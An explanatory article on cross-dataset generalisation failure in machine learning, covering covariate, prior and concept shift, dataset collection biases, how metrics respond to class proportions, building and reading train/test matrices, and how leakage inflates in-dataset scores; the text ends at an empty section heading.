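# Cross-dataset generalisation failure: why a model trained on one benchmark can score far worse on another

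## What a benchmark score measures and how datasets differ

Cross-dataset generalisation failure is a large drop in score when a machine-learning model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, even though both datasets represent the same task. For example, a classifier that finds cars in one photo collection may miss most of the cars in another. The training dataset is called the source dataset, and the test dataset is called the target dataset. A model's score on held-out examples from the source dataset is its in-dataset score, and its score on any other dataset is a cross-dataset score. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared the two kinds of score across six well-known image datasets and found that average car-classification performance fell by roughly half on datasets other than the source.

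### Benchmarks and the train/test split

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides it into four parts: a learning problem that defines what the model has to predict, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation examples, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, one of the oldest benchmarks still cited, the model has to identify a handwritten digit from zero to nine in a small grey image. The metric is accuracy, and current methods reach about 99.87%. DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped establish the benchmark format by adopting it in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from the researchers it funded. The agency wanted concrete problems with public training data, and scores on data that the builders had not seen.

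Unseen data matters because a flexible model can fit its training examples very closely and still fail on new ones. The usual remedy is to shuffle the collected examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. The average error on the n test examples is the empirical error,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. What people want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over every example that the same source could ever produce.

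Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for using a test score to estimate a model's accuracy on the distribution the test examples came from. The examples must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from that one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to check. For a model that gets 90% right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 test examples and about 2 with 1,000, so a fall from 90% to 60% on a test set of ordinary size is too large to be explained by chance.

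*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) points out that shuffling gives the training and test examples the same distribution, because both come from one pool. The test examples therefore share the pool's biases. Torralba and Efros noticed, for example, that nearly every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right. If a dataset is collected from such a search and shuffled, the handles point right in both the training and test sets, so a model that has learnt to treat a right-facing handle as part of being a mug loses no accuracy on the test pictures. Using ten times as many test pictures from the same search would only narrow the margin of error around the same inflated score.

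How a dataset is split also determines what counts as a new example, often without anyone deciding it. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If a researcher shuffles the segments before splitting them, most people will have segments in both the training and test sets, and the score estimates performance on further segments from the same 30 people. To estimate performance on new people, the researcher must hold out all the segments from some people, and the same applies to new hospitals.

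Overuse of the test set could also explain why a model scores worse elsewhere. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, warns that reusing test data invalidates the statistical guarantee behind test-set scores, because choices made after seeing the scores gradually fit the model to those particular examples. However, in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) found no overfitting from reuse on a rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Scores were very sensitive to small changes in the distribution of test examples, which suggests studying differences between datasets instead.

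### Covariate, prior and concept shift

It helps to treat a dataset as a sample from a joint distribution P(x,y), the probability of meeting input x together with label y. Any such distribution factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y|x) is how the label depends on the input. In the other factorisation, P(y) is the share of each label and P(x|y) describes what the inputs with a given label look like. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and testing. They wanted to standardise the terminology of a field that had at least half a dozen names for the same idea, and they found one paper that gave two conflicting definitions of covariate shift. The named kinds of shift are defined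 by which factor stays fixed while the other changes.

Covariate shift occurs when P(x) differs between datasets but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, dataset A might have photos of dogs in daylight and dataset B photos of dogs at dusk, all correctly labelled "dog". Since the correct rule has not changed, a model trained on A can in principle still work on B. Dockès and colleagues simulated a diagnosis task in which the target patients were older than the source patients. A flexible classifier carried over well, while one restricted to a straight-line boundary did poorly. An unchanged rule gives no such assurance for kinds of input that the source dataset lacks altogether.

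Prior shift changes P(y) but keeps P(x|y). Flu causes much the same symptoms in January and July, but the share of coughing patients who have it is very different. A model trained on January's patients will diagnose flu too often in July, because its cut-off suits a higher share of flu cases. The loss of accuracy can be small. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two classes form bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, each with variance 0.5, and the share of the upper class rises from 50% to 80%. The best cut-off then works out at about −0.23 instead of 0, and a model that keeps the old cut-off misclassifies 1.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% at the new one. When the classes are this well separated, prior shift alone cannot explain a collapse in accuracy.

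Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input receives a different label. The Dive into Deep Learning textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses soft drink names as an example, since the same can of cola is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another. A better model does not help here, because if the labels of A and B conflict on 15% of B's inputs, a model that reproduces A's labelling perfectly scores 85% on B.

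Prior shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, because P(y|x) moves in both. By Bayes' rule,

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

When flu becomes rarer, the same cough is less likely to be flu, even though the definition of the disease hasn't changed. A covariate shift can also change the share of each label as a side effect, so you can't tell which kind of shift is present just by counting labels in the two datasets.

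Knowing how the labels arose helps distinguish types of dataset shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems where the input determines the label, and "prior shift" only for problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing an image of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, but it might change a doctor's verdict of "suspicious" reached by looking at the lesion.

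Both factors can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left this case out because they considered it rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Their claim that it is rarer looks doubtful for datasets built by separate teams. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* traced drops in performance between institutions to changes in the data, and describes all five shift types in Castro and colleagues' medical version of this scheme as relevant to its three datasets. It is still useful to distinguish the cases where only one factor changes, because each has its own symptoms.

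### Four biases in how people collect data

Differences between benchmarks come mostly from ordinary decisions made while collecting the data. Torralba and Efros named four of these decisions for image datasets, and researchers still use their names for them.

Selection bias comes from how examples are chosen for a dataset. One team collects street scenes, another nature scenes, and a third whatever images a keyword search returns. Dockès and colleagues describe a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans, in which the people scanned were smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. A winning model had little opportunity to learn that other lung diseases can resemble cancer.

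According to Castro and colleagues, the resulting shift depends on how collectors selected the data. If they selected by the image's appearance, for example by discarding blurred scans, P(x) changes and the shift is a covariate shift. If they selected by the label, for example by balancing the classes or recruiting from a hospital ward, it is a prior shift. Selecting by both is worse because it can create a link between image and label that does not exist in the wider population. Castro and colleagues consider this kind of selection typical of curated benchmarks.

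Capture bias comes from how people take pictures. For example, photographers tend to put the object in the centre and turn mugs the same way round. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) links this bias mainly to covariate shift.

Category bias, also called label bias, arises because everyday categories have vague boundaries. Different labellers can label the same thing "grass" or "lawn", or "painting" or "picture", and these differences produce concept shift.

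Negative set bias occurs when a dataset's pictures without the target object don't represent the rest of the world well. A dataset for recognising boats, for example, also needs pictures without boats. If none of these show empty rivers or lakes, a model can do well by detecting water. On a target dataset with many pictures of empty lakes, it will then report boats that are not there.

Tommasi and colleagues class negative set bias, along with category bias, as a difference in the conditional distributions. This is correct for P(x|y), because the "not a boat" images look different in the two datasets. But an empty lake is not a boat in either dataset, so P(y|x) can stay the same, and under the first factorisation the bias is then a covariate shift. It becomes concept shift only when the negatives include unlabelled positives. Tommasi and colleagues found something close to this in collections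 where an image labelled "people" might also contain a car.

### What the metrics do when the label proportions change

Even a model that behaves identically on two datasets can receive very different scores, because some metrics depend on the share of positive cases, π. Two rates describe the behaviour of a yes/no detector at a fixed cut-off. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positive cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive. Four summary metrics appear again and again in cross-dataset work:

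| Metric | Definition | When only the label proportions change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | Moves, unless sensitivity equals specificity |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | Moves |
| Average precision | Precision averaged over the rising levels of recall as the cut-off drops | Moves |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, ties counting half | Stays the same |

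A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, tested on 1,000 cases of which half are positive, flags 450 of the 500 positives and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 negatives. Its precision is 450/500, or 0.90, and its F1 is also 0.90. If only 5% of the 1,000 cases are positive, the same detector flags 45 of the 50 positives and 95 of the 950 negatives, so its precision falls to 45/140, about 0.32, and its F1 falls to 0.47.

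Accuracy is 0.90 both times only because sensitivity and specificity are equal in this example. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity, where π is the share of positives. In their calculation, with sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90%, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 as the positive share falls from a half to one in a thousand, while F1 drops from 0.842 to 0.016. Accuracy can mislead even when it stays steady. In the 5% dataset above, a rule that never flags anything scores 0.95, compared with the detector's 0.90.

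Average precision and AUC depend on how a model ranks the cases. To isolate the effect of class proportions, Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated every negative 99 times, which cut the positive share to 1%. AUC stayed at 0.866. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, but the score expected from a random ranking also fell, from 0.512 to about 0.011.

That makes AUC the natural choice for comparing datasets with different proportions. In the breast-mass study, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from the company iCAD. The detector from the worked example would have a precision of about 0.89, 0.76 and more than 0.99 on these sets, respectively. AUC can still fall under covariate or concept shift. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative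 than the ROC Plot* that the ROC curve, from which AUC is calculated, can look reassuring when positives are rare and most alarms are false. AUC also needs enough cases of both kinds, and on the iCAD set it would depend on only two benign cases.

Anyone who has the underlying rates can take the proportions out of the comparison. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the formula:

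precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r),

where TPR is sensitivity, FPR is one minus specificity, and r is the number of positives per negative. Put the same r into the formula for both datasets, and whatever difference remains has some other source. In the worked example, resetting r from 1/19 to 1 brings precision back from 0.32 to 0.90.

This correction will not fully remove most real gaps. If a model trained on dataset A still scores much lower on dataset B, B may contain kinds of input that A lacked. The model may have relied on a shortcut, a feature such as the water around the boats that predicts the label in A but is not part of the task. B's labellers may have used a different definition. Or B may be harder, so that even a model trained on it would do badly. These causes need different remedies, but the two scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

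## Building a train/test matrix across datasets

A train/test matrix is a table with one row for each source dataset and one column for each target dataset. The diagonal holds the in-dataset scores, and the other cells hold the cross-dataset scores. For two datasets, A and B, a model trained on A fills two of the four cells, and a second model of the same kind trained on B fills the other two. The second model's score on B is the target baseline. If both models score low on B, it may simply be the harder dataset.

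The cells in the matrix are comparable only if they differ in nothing but their datasets, so most of the work is keeping everything else fixed.

### Choosing datasets and mapping their labels

The first step is to choose datasets whose builders claim the same task and find out where each one got its examples, since datasets with different names can share a source. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, collected recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) to see how well diagnostic models carry over to a new hospital. They merged databases with a common origin, such as PTB and PTB-XL, so that no model would train on one part of a source and then be tested on another part as if it were new. They also left out a database of 74 half-hour recordings, because the others held thousands of recordings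 of at most two and a half minutes.

The next step is to map all the labels to a shared set. A model cannot predict a label that its training dataset lacks, so unmatched labels would show up in the matrix as failures to generalise. One of the five ECG sources used a different medical coding standard from the other four, so Leinonen and colleagues wrote a conversion table with two cardiologists. They merged finer labels into broader ones, for example three kinds of atrial fibrillation into one, and kept only labels that occurred at least 50 times in at least four sources.

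The fifth source did not record whether an abnormal ECG was in sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, so the researchers trained a model on the other four sources to guess this label from the remaining diagnoses. Guessed labels can make transfer look better than it is, because they reflect how the other sources were labelled. It is safer to drop such a label or report it separately.

For numeric targets, the mapping has to cover units and axes. Santos, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*, estimated the force between people's feet and the ground from motion-capture markers. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test values. When they rotated the marker positions to a common heading but left the forces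 in the axes of the floor plate, R² for the front-to-back force fell from 0.675 to 0.108. Both figures come from a single dataset, but if only one of two datasets had this mismatch, the result would look just like a failure to generalise.

### Shared labels and similar labels in object detection

Label mapping is harder when the datasets have very different vocabularies. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, built a four-by-four matrix for object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object and naming it. COCO and Objects365 contain varied everyday scenes, with 80 and 365 object classes. Cityscapes and BDD100k contain street scenes for driving research, with 8 and 10 classes. The researchers trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, on each dataset with the same schedule, then tested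 all four models on all four datasets without further training. They measured average precision, averaged over the classes and over stricter and looser rules for how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

Each train/test pair received two scores. Shared-label scoring counts only the classes that both datasets have, and discards predictions with any other label. A model trained on Objects365 is not penalised for detecting a lamp in a dataset that has no lamp class. Similar-label scoring keeps the predicted boxes but renames each predicted class to the target class with the closest meaning, as long as the similarity is at least 0.6. The similarity comes from CLIP, a model that represents texts as vectors, with related texts close together.

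The grid below gives the shared-label score first and the similar-label score in brackets.

| Source ↓ / Target → | COCO | Objects365 | Cityscapes | BDD100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.046 (0.082) | 0.206 (0.235) | 0.131 (0.160) |
| Objects365 | 0.286 (0.322) | 0.198 | 0.268 (0.296) | 0.103 (0.132) |
| Cityscapes | 0.015 (0.030) | 0.020 (0.032) | 0.402 | 0.025 (0.040) |
| BDD100k | 0.019 (0.038) | 0.102 (0.124) | 0.275 (0.287) | 0.298 |

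Chakraborty and colleagues print the grid with the sources as columns, but part of their discussion reads the rows as sources. That reading makes Cityscapes the best source, whereas the table's headings make it the worst, which also fits the paper's abstract. A published matrix should have "source" and "target" written on its axes, and readers should check that the text agrees with those labels.

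The cleanest comparison is in the Cityscapes column, because BDD100k has all eight Cityscapes classes. On the same images and classes, the model trained on Cityscapes scores 0.402 and the one trained on BDD100k scores 0.275. Similar-label scoring adds only 0.012, so missing label names explain very little of this drop. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute most of the loss in their hardest transfers to differences in the images. That is plausible, but their design cannot establish it, because they did not equalise the training sets and because two datasets can use the same label name for different things.

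Most of the other cells are harder to compare with the diagonal. The COCO-trained model scores 0.376 on COCO, averaged over 80 classes, and 0.206 on Cityscapes, averaged over eight at most. Rescoring the diagonal for each pair of datasets on only their shared classes fixes this and needs no new training.

The benefit of similar-label scoring is also uncertain. In the grid it adds between 0.012 and 0.036. For the transfer from Objects365 to BDD100k, the grid gives a gain of 0.029, but a separate table in the paper gives 0.25.

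### Equal training sizes and no shared examples

A large source dataset can look like a good one just because it is large. Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Community Drug Response Prediction Models*, tested six models that predict how strongly a drug inhibits a cancer cell line. Their five datasets ranged from 4,941 to 286,665 measurements. Models trained on the largest, CTRPv2, generalised best, while those trained on the two smallest mostly had R² scores near or below zero on other datasets. Partin and colleagues suggest that CTRPv2 does well because it is larger and more diverse, but the matrix cannot separate the two effects.

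Researchers can separate them by drawing as many training examples from every source as the smallest dataset contains, and repeating this with several random draws. This throws away data, so a second matrix at full size is useful for anyone who only wants to know which available dataset to train on. Equal counts also don't guarantee equal information. A sample of 4,941 measurements from CTRPv2, which covers 494 drugs, would still be more varied than the smallest dataset, which covers 16.

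Examples that appear in two datasets make transfer between them look better than it is. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification and Detection*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) built a matrix from six image datasets with the same four classes. They computed a hash, a short code derived from the pixels, for every image so that they could find identical images even if the file names differed. All 4,062 grape images in the PlantVillage dataset also appeared in the New Plant Diseases dataset. A model trained on PlantVillage scored 100% on New Plant Diseases but 17% on GVLiD, a set of photos taken in vineyards. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%.

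Exact matching by a hash of the pixels misses copies that have been resized or re-saved. PlantVillage shares only 89 identical images with a third dataset, PDR2018, yet models transfer between them with about 99% accuracy. The two datasets may be that similar, or one may contain altered copies of the other's images. A near-duplicate search can find such copies. For *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a Vietnamese model that matches images with text, researchers used a network trained to detect copied images and found that 401 of one dataset's 558 test images were near-duplicates of images in another dataset's training set.

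Duplicates inflate some models' scores more than others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, studied models trained on human ratings to score image captions. They found 68.4% of the Polaris test set in the training set of another collection, Spica, almost always with the same human ratings. When they retrained a model called Pearl without the duplicates, its agreement with human ratings on Polaris fell from 61.3 to 57.6 on a scale with a maximum near 100.

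Removing any training data can weaken a model, so Zhang and colleagues also compared groups of test examples. The duplicates had raised Pearl's score by 6.4 points on the duplicated examples and by 1.2 points on examples with unseen images. As a control, they removed the same amount of similar data but kept the duplicates, and the full gain on duplicated examples remained. For another model, DENEB, the duplicates inflated the score by less than one point. Since nobody can tell in advance which models will memorise duplicates, it is best to remove them all.

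Images that appear in both the training and test datasets should be deleted from the training side where possible, so that every model in a column is tested on the same images. *ViCLIP-OT* deleted them from the test side and had only 157 test images left. If one dataset contains all of another, as New Plant Diseases does, the matrix should include only one of them.

### One model, one tuning rule and one threshold

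The architecture, starting weights and tuning budget should be the same for every source dataset. Santos and colleagues, for example, gave each model 60 tuning trials on each dataset and chose settings by the score on one held-out person from that dataset.

The target dataset's labels must play no part in tuning, or the cross-dataset score will no longer estimate how the model would do on an unlabelled dataset. Researchers can easily break this rule by accident, for instance by stopping training when the target score peaks. *PhysAgent* (2026), a paper on estimating heart rate from video, sets out a strict version in which researchers use target labels only to compute the final metrics, after the model has made its predictions. Researchers should likewise rescale inputs using statistics from the source dataset.

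It also helps to decide in advance which saved version of a model to test. Within a single training run of Pearl, the validation score changed by at most 0.5 points between passes over the data, while the score on an outside test set differed by up to 5.0 points. Someone who chose the version after seeing the results could therefore make the drop look large or small.

The metric also needs a threshold rule, because the share of positive cases can differ enormously between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied the detection of facial action units, small muscle movements such as raising the cheeks or the upper lip. The raised upper lip is present in 64.8% of the labelled examples in one of the study's datasets, BP4D+, and in 1.1% in another, UNBC. The study used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 throughout. When the model moved to an unseen dataset, F1 for this action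 unit fell by 0.472 on average, while AUC fell by only 0.071. The model's ability to rank the examples mostly carried over, but the cut-off did not suit the new proportions.

A sensible default is to report AUC together with F1 at a cut-off chosen on the source dataset. Choosing the cut-off on the target dataset instead measures how well the model could do after someone had labelled some target examples, which must then stay out of the test set.

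### Repeating runs and reporting the spread

Even an in-dataset score depends on which examples are in the test set. Hinduja and colleagues measured this on BP4D+ by randomly dividing its people into three groups, training on two and testing on the third. They repeated the division four times. For one rare action unit, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 depending on who was in the test group. Averaged over the twelve action units, the 95% margin was ±0.065 for F1 and ±0.034 for AUC.

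They conclude that 17 published results on BP4D+, which range from 0.627 to 0.668, are too close together to rank reliably, but this goes too far. The ±0.065 is the typical margin for one action unit in one test group, while a published result averages over all action units and test groups. If these varied independently, the margin for the average would be only about ±0.013. Noise could then still explain some of the smallest gains in the list, but not the gap between the best and worst results.

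Each source of noise needs its own kind of repetition. New random seeds show how much the training process varies, and new splits of the source show how much depends on the particular training examples. Partin and colleagues used ten fixed splits for every model and filled each cell with the mean score,

g[s,t] = (1/N) Σ g[s,t,n],

where s is the source, t the target, and n one of the N = 10 splits. They reported the standard deviation beside each mean. The target examples were the same in all ten runs of a cross-dataset cell, however, so the spread leaves out the luck of the test set. To capture it, resample the target examples with replacement and recompute the score many times. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole images together with all their ratings, since ratings of the same image are not independent.

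Three seeds are a practical minimum, and both Zhang and Santos used three. The published matrix should include every cell with its spread, because a list of selected pairs can leave out the direction in which transfer fails.

### Pairwise testing and leave-one-dataset-out

Pairwise testing fills the matrix by training on one dataset at a time. Leave-one-dataset-out trains a model on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. With four datasets, A, B, C and D, pairwise testing shows how a model trained on A scores on D, while leave-one-dataset-out shows how a model trained on A, B and C scores on D.

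Pairwise results are more useful for diagnosis than pooled ones because they show which datasets transfer to which. In the object detection grid, the model trained on Objects365 scores 0.286 on COCO, while the one trained on COCO scores 0.046 on Objects365. A pooled model would hide this difference. But a pairwise score poorly predicts performance on a new dataset if the developer would train on several datasets together.

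Leave-one-dataset-out testing comes closer to forecasting performance on a new source. Leinonen and colleagues compared it with ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the examples and tests on each portion in turn. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance on a new source, even when the training data came from several hospitals. Leaving out a whole source gave estimates with almost no bias, although they varied more.

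Hinduja and colleagues recommend leave-one-dataset-out because the test set doesn't depend on a random split of people. This removes that source of noise, but the result still depends on which datasets exist. In their study of five datasets, F1 for the raised-cheek action unit was 0.848 on BP4D+ and 0.419 on UNBC. They tested only one model and made no pairwise comparison, so we can't conclude from their results that the method ranks models more reliably.

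Leaving out one dataset at a time can mislead when two of the datasets are closely related. BP4D+ is a follow-up to BP4D, so when either is left out, the other remains in the training data. For all twelve action units, the highest F1 came on one of these two datasets. They also have the highest share of positive cases for most action units, which by itself raises F1, so their relationship may not be the main reason for the high scores. Leaving out both together would show whether it is.

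The two designs also differ in how much computation they need. With d datasets, both require d trained models per seed, but leave-one-dataset-out processes d − 1 times as much training data (four times as much for five datasets), because every dataset enters d − 1 pools. Pairwise testing needs d² test runs instead of d, but these usually take little compute. Each pairwise comparison needs only labels that its two datasets share, whereas a pooled model is easiest to train on labels that all the datasets share.

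A pooled model may beat every single-source model just because it saw more examples. Capping the pool at the size of one source shows whether variety helps by itself. *PhysAgent* includes models trained on two sources at a time, so readers can see what a third adds.

### How leakage creates a false drop

The diagonal needs as much checking as the other cells, because an inflated in-dataset score exaggerates the drop. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found inflated scores for two well-known hate speech detectors, whose developers had reported F1 scores above 90 on a set of tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither.

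The first detector turns each word into a list of numbers and uses them to classify tweets. Its developers had learned the numbers from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets and their labels. When Arango and colleagues learned them from the training tweets alone, the average F1 over the three classes fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

The developers of the second detector had copied the hateful tweets to balance the classes, so that each appeared three times, before dividing the data for cross-validation. Copies of the same tweet therefore ended up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues divided the data first and copied only the training tweets, average F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

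If a share p of the data goes into the test set, the chance that a hateful test tweet has at least one copy in the training set is 1 − p², or about 98% for p = 0.15. Arango and colleagues' figure of 38% understates the leak because it is the chance, 3p(1 − p), that any given hateful tweet appears in both the training and test sets. Nearly all the remaining hateful tweets are only in the training set, where they cannot affect the score.

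Arango and colleagues then tested both detectors on a different set of tweets, from the SemEval 2019 competition, counting a prediction of "sexist" or "racist" as hateful.

| Detector | Published method | Leak removed | On SemEval | Apparent drop | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93.1 | 73.1 | 47.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 |
| Second | 94.5 | 79.6 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 32.4 |

Leakage accounts for 44% of the first detector's apparent drop and 32% of the second's. These shares are approximate, because the in-dataset scores average over three classes and the SemEval scores over two. In their review of the field, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) put the drops at around 30 points, which fits the corrected figures.

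Even the corrected scores may be too high. One person wrote 44% of the sexist tweets in the source dataset, and another wrote 96% of the racist ones, so a model could do well by recognising their style. When Arango and colleagues kept each person's tweets on one side of the split, the detectors scored 43.9 and 34.9, lower than on SemEval. However, two of the three test sets were mostly hateful while the training sets were mostly not. This difference probably lowered the scores too, so the absence of a cross-dataset drop can't be taken at face value. Because one person wrote nearly all the racist tweets, no split of this dataset can give a reliable source baseline for racism by other authors.

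The same kind of leak occurs outside hate speech research. Partin and colleagues split drug and cell line pairs at random between training and test sets. One of their datasets, CCLE, covers about 97% of the possible pairs of its 24 drugs and 411 cell lines, so almost every drug and cell line in the test set also appears in training. The in-dataset score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform on new drugs.

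Santos and colleagues measured the effect by training the same models under two kinds of split. R² was 0.040 to 0.194 higher when the same person's movements appeared in both the training and test sets than when each person was left out in turn. For one model, removing the overlap lowered the in-dataset score from 0.790 to 0.648. Models transferred between the two laboratories still did worse than predicting the average, so in that case the generalisation failure was real, though smaller than the original score suggested.

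## Reading the matrix

Torralba and Efros built one of the earliest train/test matrices for image recognition, using six datasets with labelled cars and people: SUN09 and LabelMe, which centre on whole scenes; Caltech-101 and MSRC, which centre on single objects; and PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. From each dataset they took 500 images with a car and 2,000 without, and trained a classifier to find the images with a car. They then tested every classifier on 50 images with a car and 1,000 without from each dataset, and averaged the results of 20 runs.

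The scores are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. About 5% of the test images contain a car, so a random ranking would score about 5.

| Source ↓ / Target → | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean of other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
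| PASCAL VOC | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** | 26.8 |

### Rows, columns and the diagonal

Each row shows how well a classifier trained on one dataset does on the others. The classifier trained on MSRC scores 68.4 on MSRC, but between 9.3 and 40.3 on the other datasets. Each column shows how hard one dataset is as a test. SUN09 is hard for all six classifiers. The one trained on it scores only 28.2, and none of the others scores above 14.7.

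The highest score is on the diagonal in every column except PASCAL VOC, where the classifier trained on ImageNet scores 36.0 and the one trained on PASCAL VOC scores 35.2. The table gives no spread across the 20 runs, so the 0.8 gap may be noise.

The diagonal averages 53.4 and the other 30 cells average 27.5, a drop of about 26 points. The size of the drop depends partly on which datasets are in the matrix. Without Caltech-101 and MSRC, which have the two highest in-dataset scores, the averages are 38.7 and 22.6. The drop is then about 16 points, which is still large.

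Torralba and Efros found similar drops in three other matrices. For finding images that contain a person, the average fell from 43.7 to 23.4. For object detection, it fell from 72.4 to 44.8 for cars and from 71.1 to 45.6 for people. They report a 48% drop for car detection, but the drop calculated from their averages is 38%.

### How percent drop can mislead

Torralba and Efros summarise each row by its percent drop, which is the in-dataset score minus the mean score on the other datasets, divided by the in-dataset score. A classifier can have a larger drop and still score higher on other datasets. For cars, the drop is 40% for ImageNet and 7% for PASCAL VOC, but the classifier trained on ImageNet has the higher mean score on the other datasets, 34.4 against 32.6. PASCAL VOC has the smaller drop because its in-dataset score is only 35.2, compared with 57.4 for ImageNet.

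The results for people are stranger. The classifier trained on ImageNet scores 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on average elsewhere, a drop of minus 63%. Taken literally, the classifier improved by leaving its own dataset. Comparing each score with that target's own baseline gives a different picture:

| Target | Score of ImageNet classifier | Change from source baseline (20.7) | Target baseline | Change from target baseline |
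|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 8.9 | −11.8 | 16.1 | −7.2 |
| LabelMe | 11.1 | −9.6 | 26.6 | −15.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.8 | −8.9 | 20.7 | −8.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 76.7 | +56.0 | 99.6 | −22.9 |
| MSRC | 61.0 | +40.3 | 78.4 | −17.4 |
| Mean | 33.9 | +13.2 | 48.3 | −14.4 |

The whole gain comes from Caltech-101 and MSRC, which are easy tests. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 finds the people in that dataset almost perfectly, scoring 99.6, so a score of 76.7 on it is a loss of 22.9 points. Every score in the row is lower than its target baseline.

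Row averages also aren't directly comparable, because each one leaves out a different column. For people, ImageNet averages 33.9 and Caltech-101 averages 25.0, but ImageNet's average includes the easy Caltech-101 test, while Caltech-101's includes the much harder ImageNet test. On the four targets that both averages include, Caltech-101 scores higher, at 25.6 to ImageNet's 23.2.

Torralba and Efros conclude that Caltech-101 shows virtually no generalisation and should have been retired long ago. Their results for classifying images of people don't support singling it out, but their car detection results do. On the same four targets, the detector trained on Caltech-101 averages 19.8 and the one trained on ImageNet averages 47.6.

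Tommasi and colleagues criticise percent drop because it discards the in-dataset score. A 75% drop from a score of 100 means something different from a 75% drop from 25. They propose another measure,

CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Self − Mean others)/100)),

where Self is the in-dataset score and a value above 0.5 indicates a drop. They describe CD as running from 0 to 1, but the difference between two scores can't exceed 100 points, so CD can't exceed 0.73. It also ranks results exactly as the plain difference in points would, and the plain difference is easier to read.

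A drop can still shrink in percent while growing in points. Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 kinds of object on the Caltech-256 dataset, first with hand-designed image features and then with features from a neural network. With the neural features, the percent drop fell slightly, from 51.5% to 47.9%, but the drop in points grew from 13 to 35. The average score on the other two datasets tripled, from about 12 to 38. Someone who needs a classifier for those datasets should care most about the tripling, which neither kind of drop shows, so the cross-dataset score should always appear beside any drop.

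### Source and target baselines

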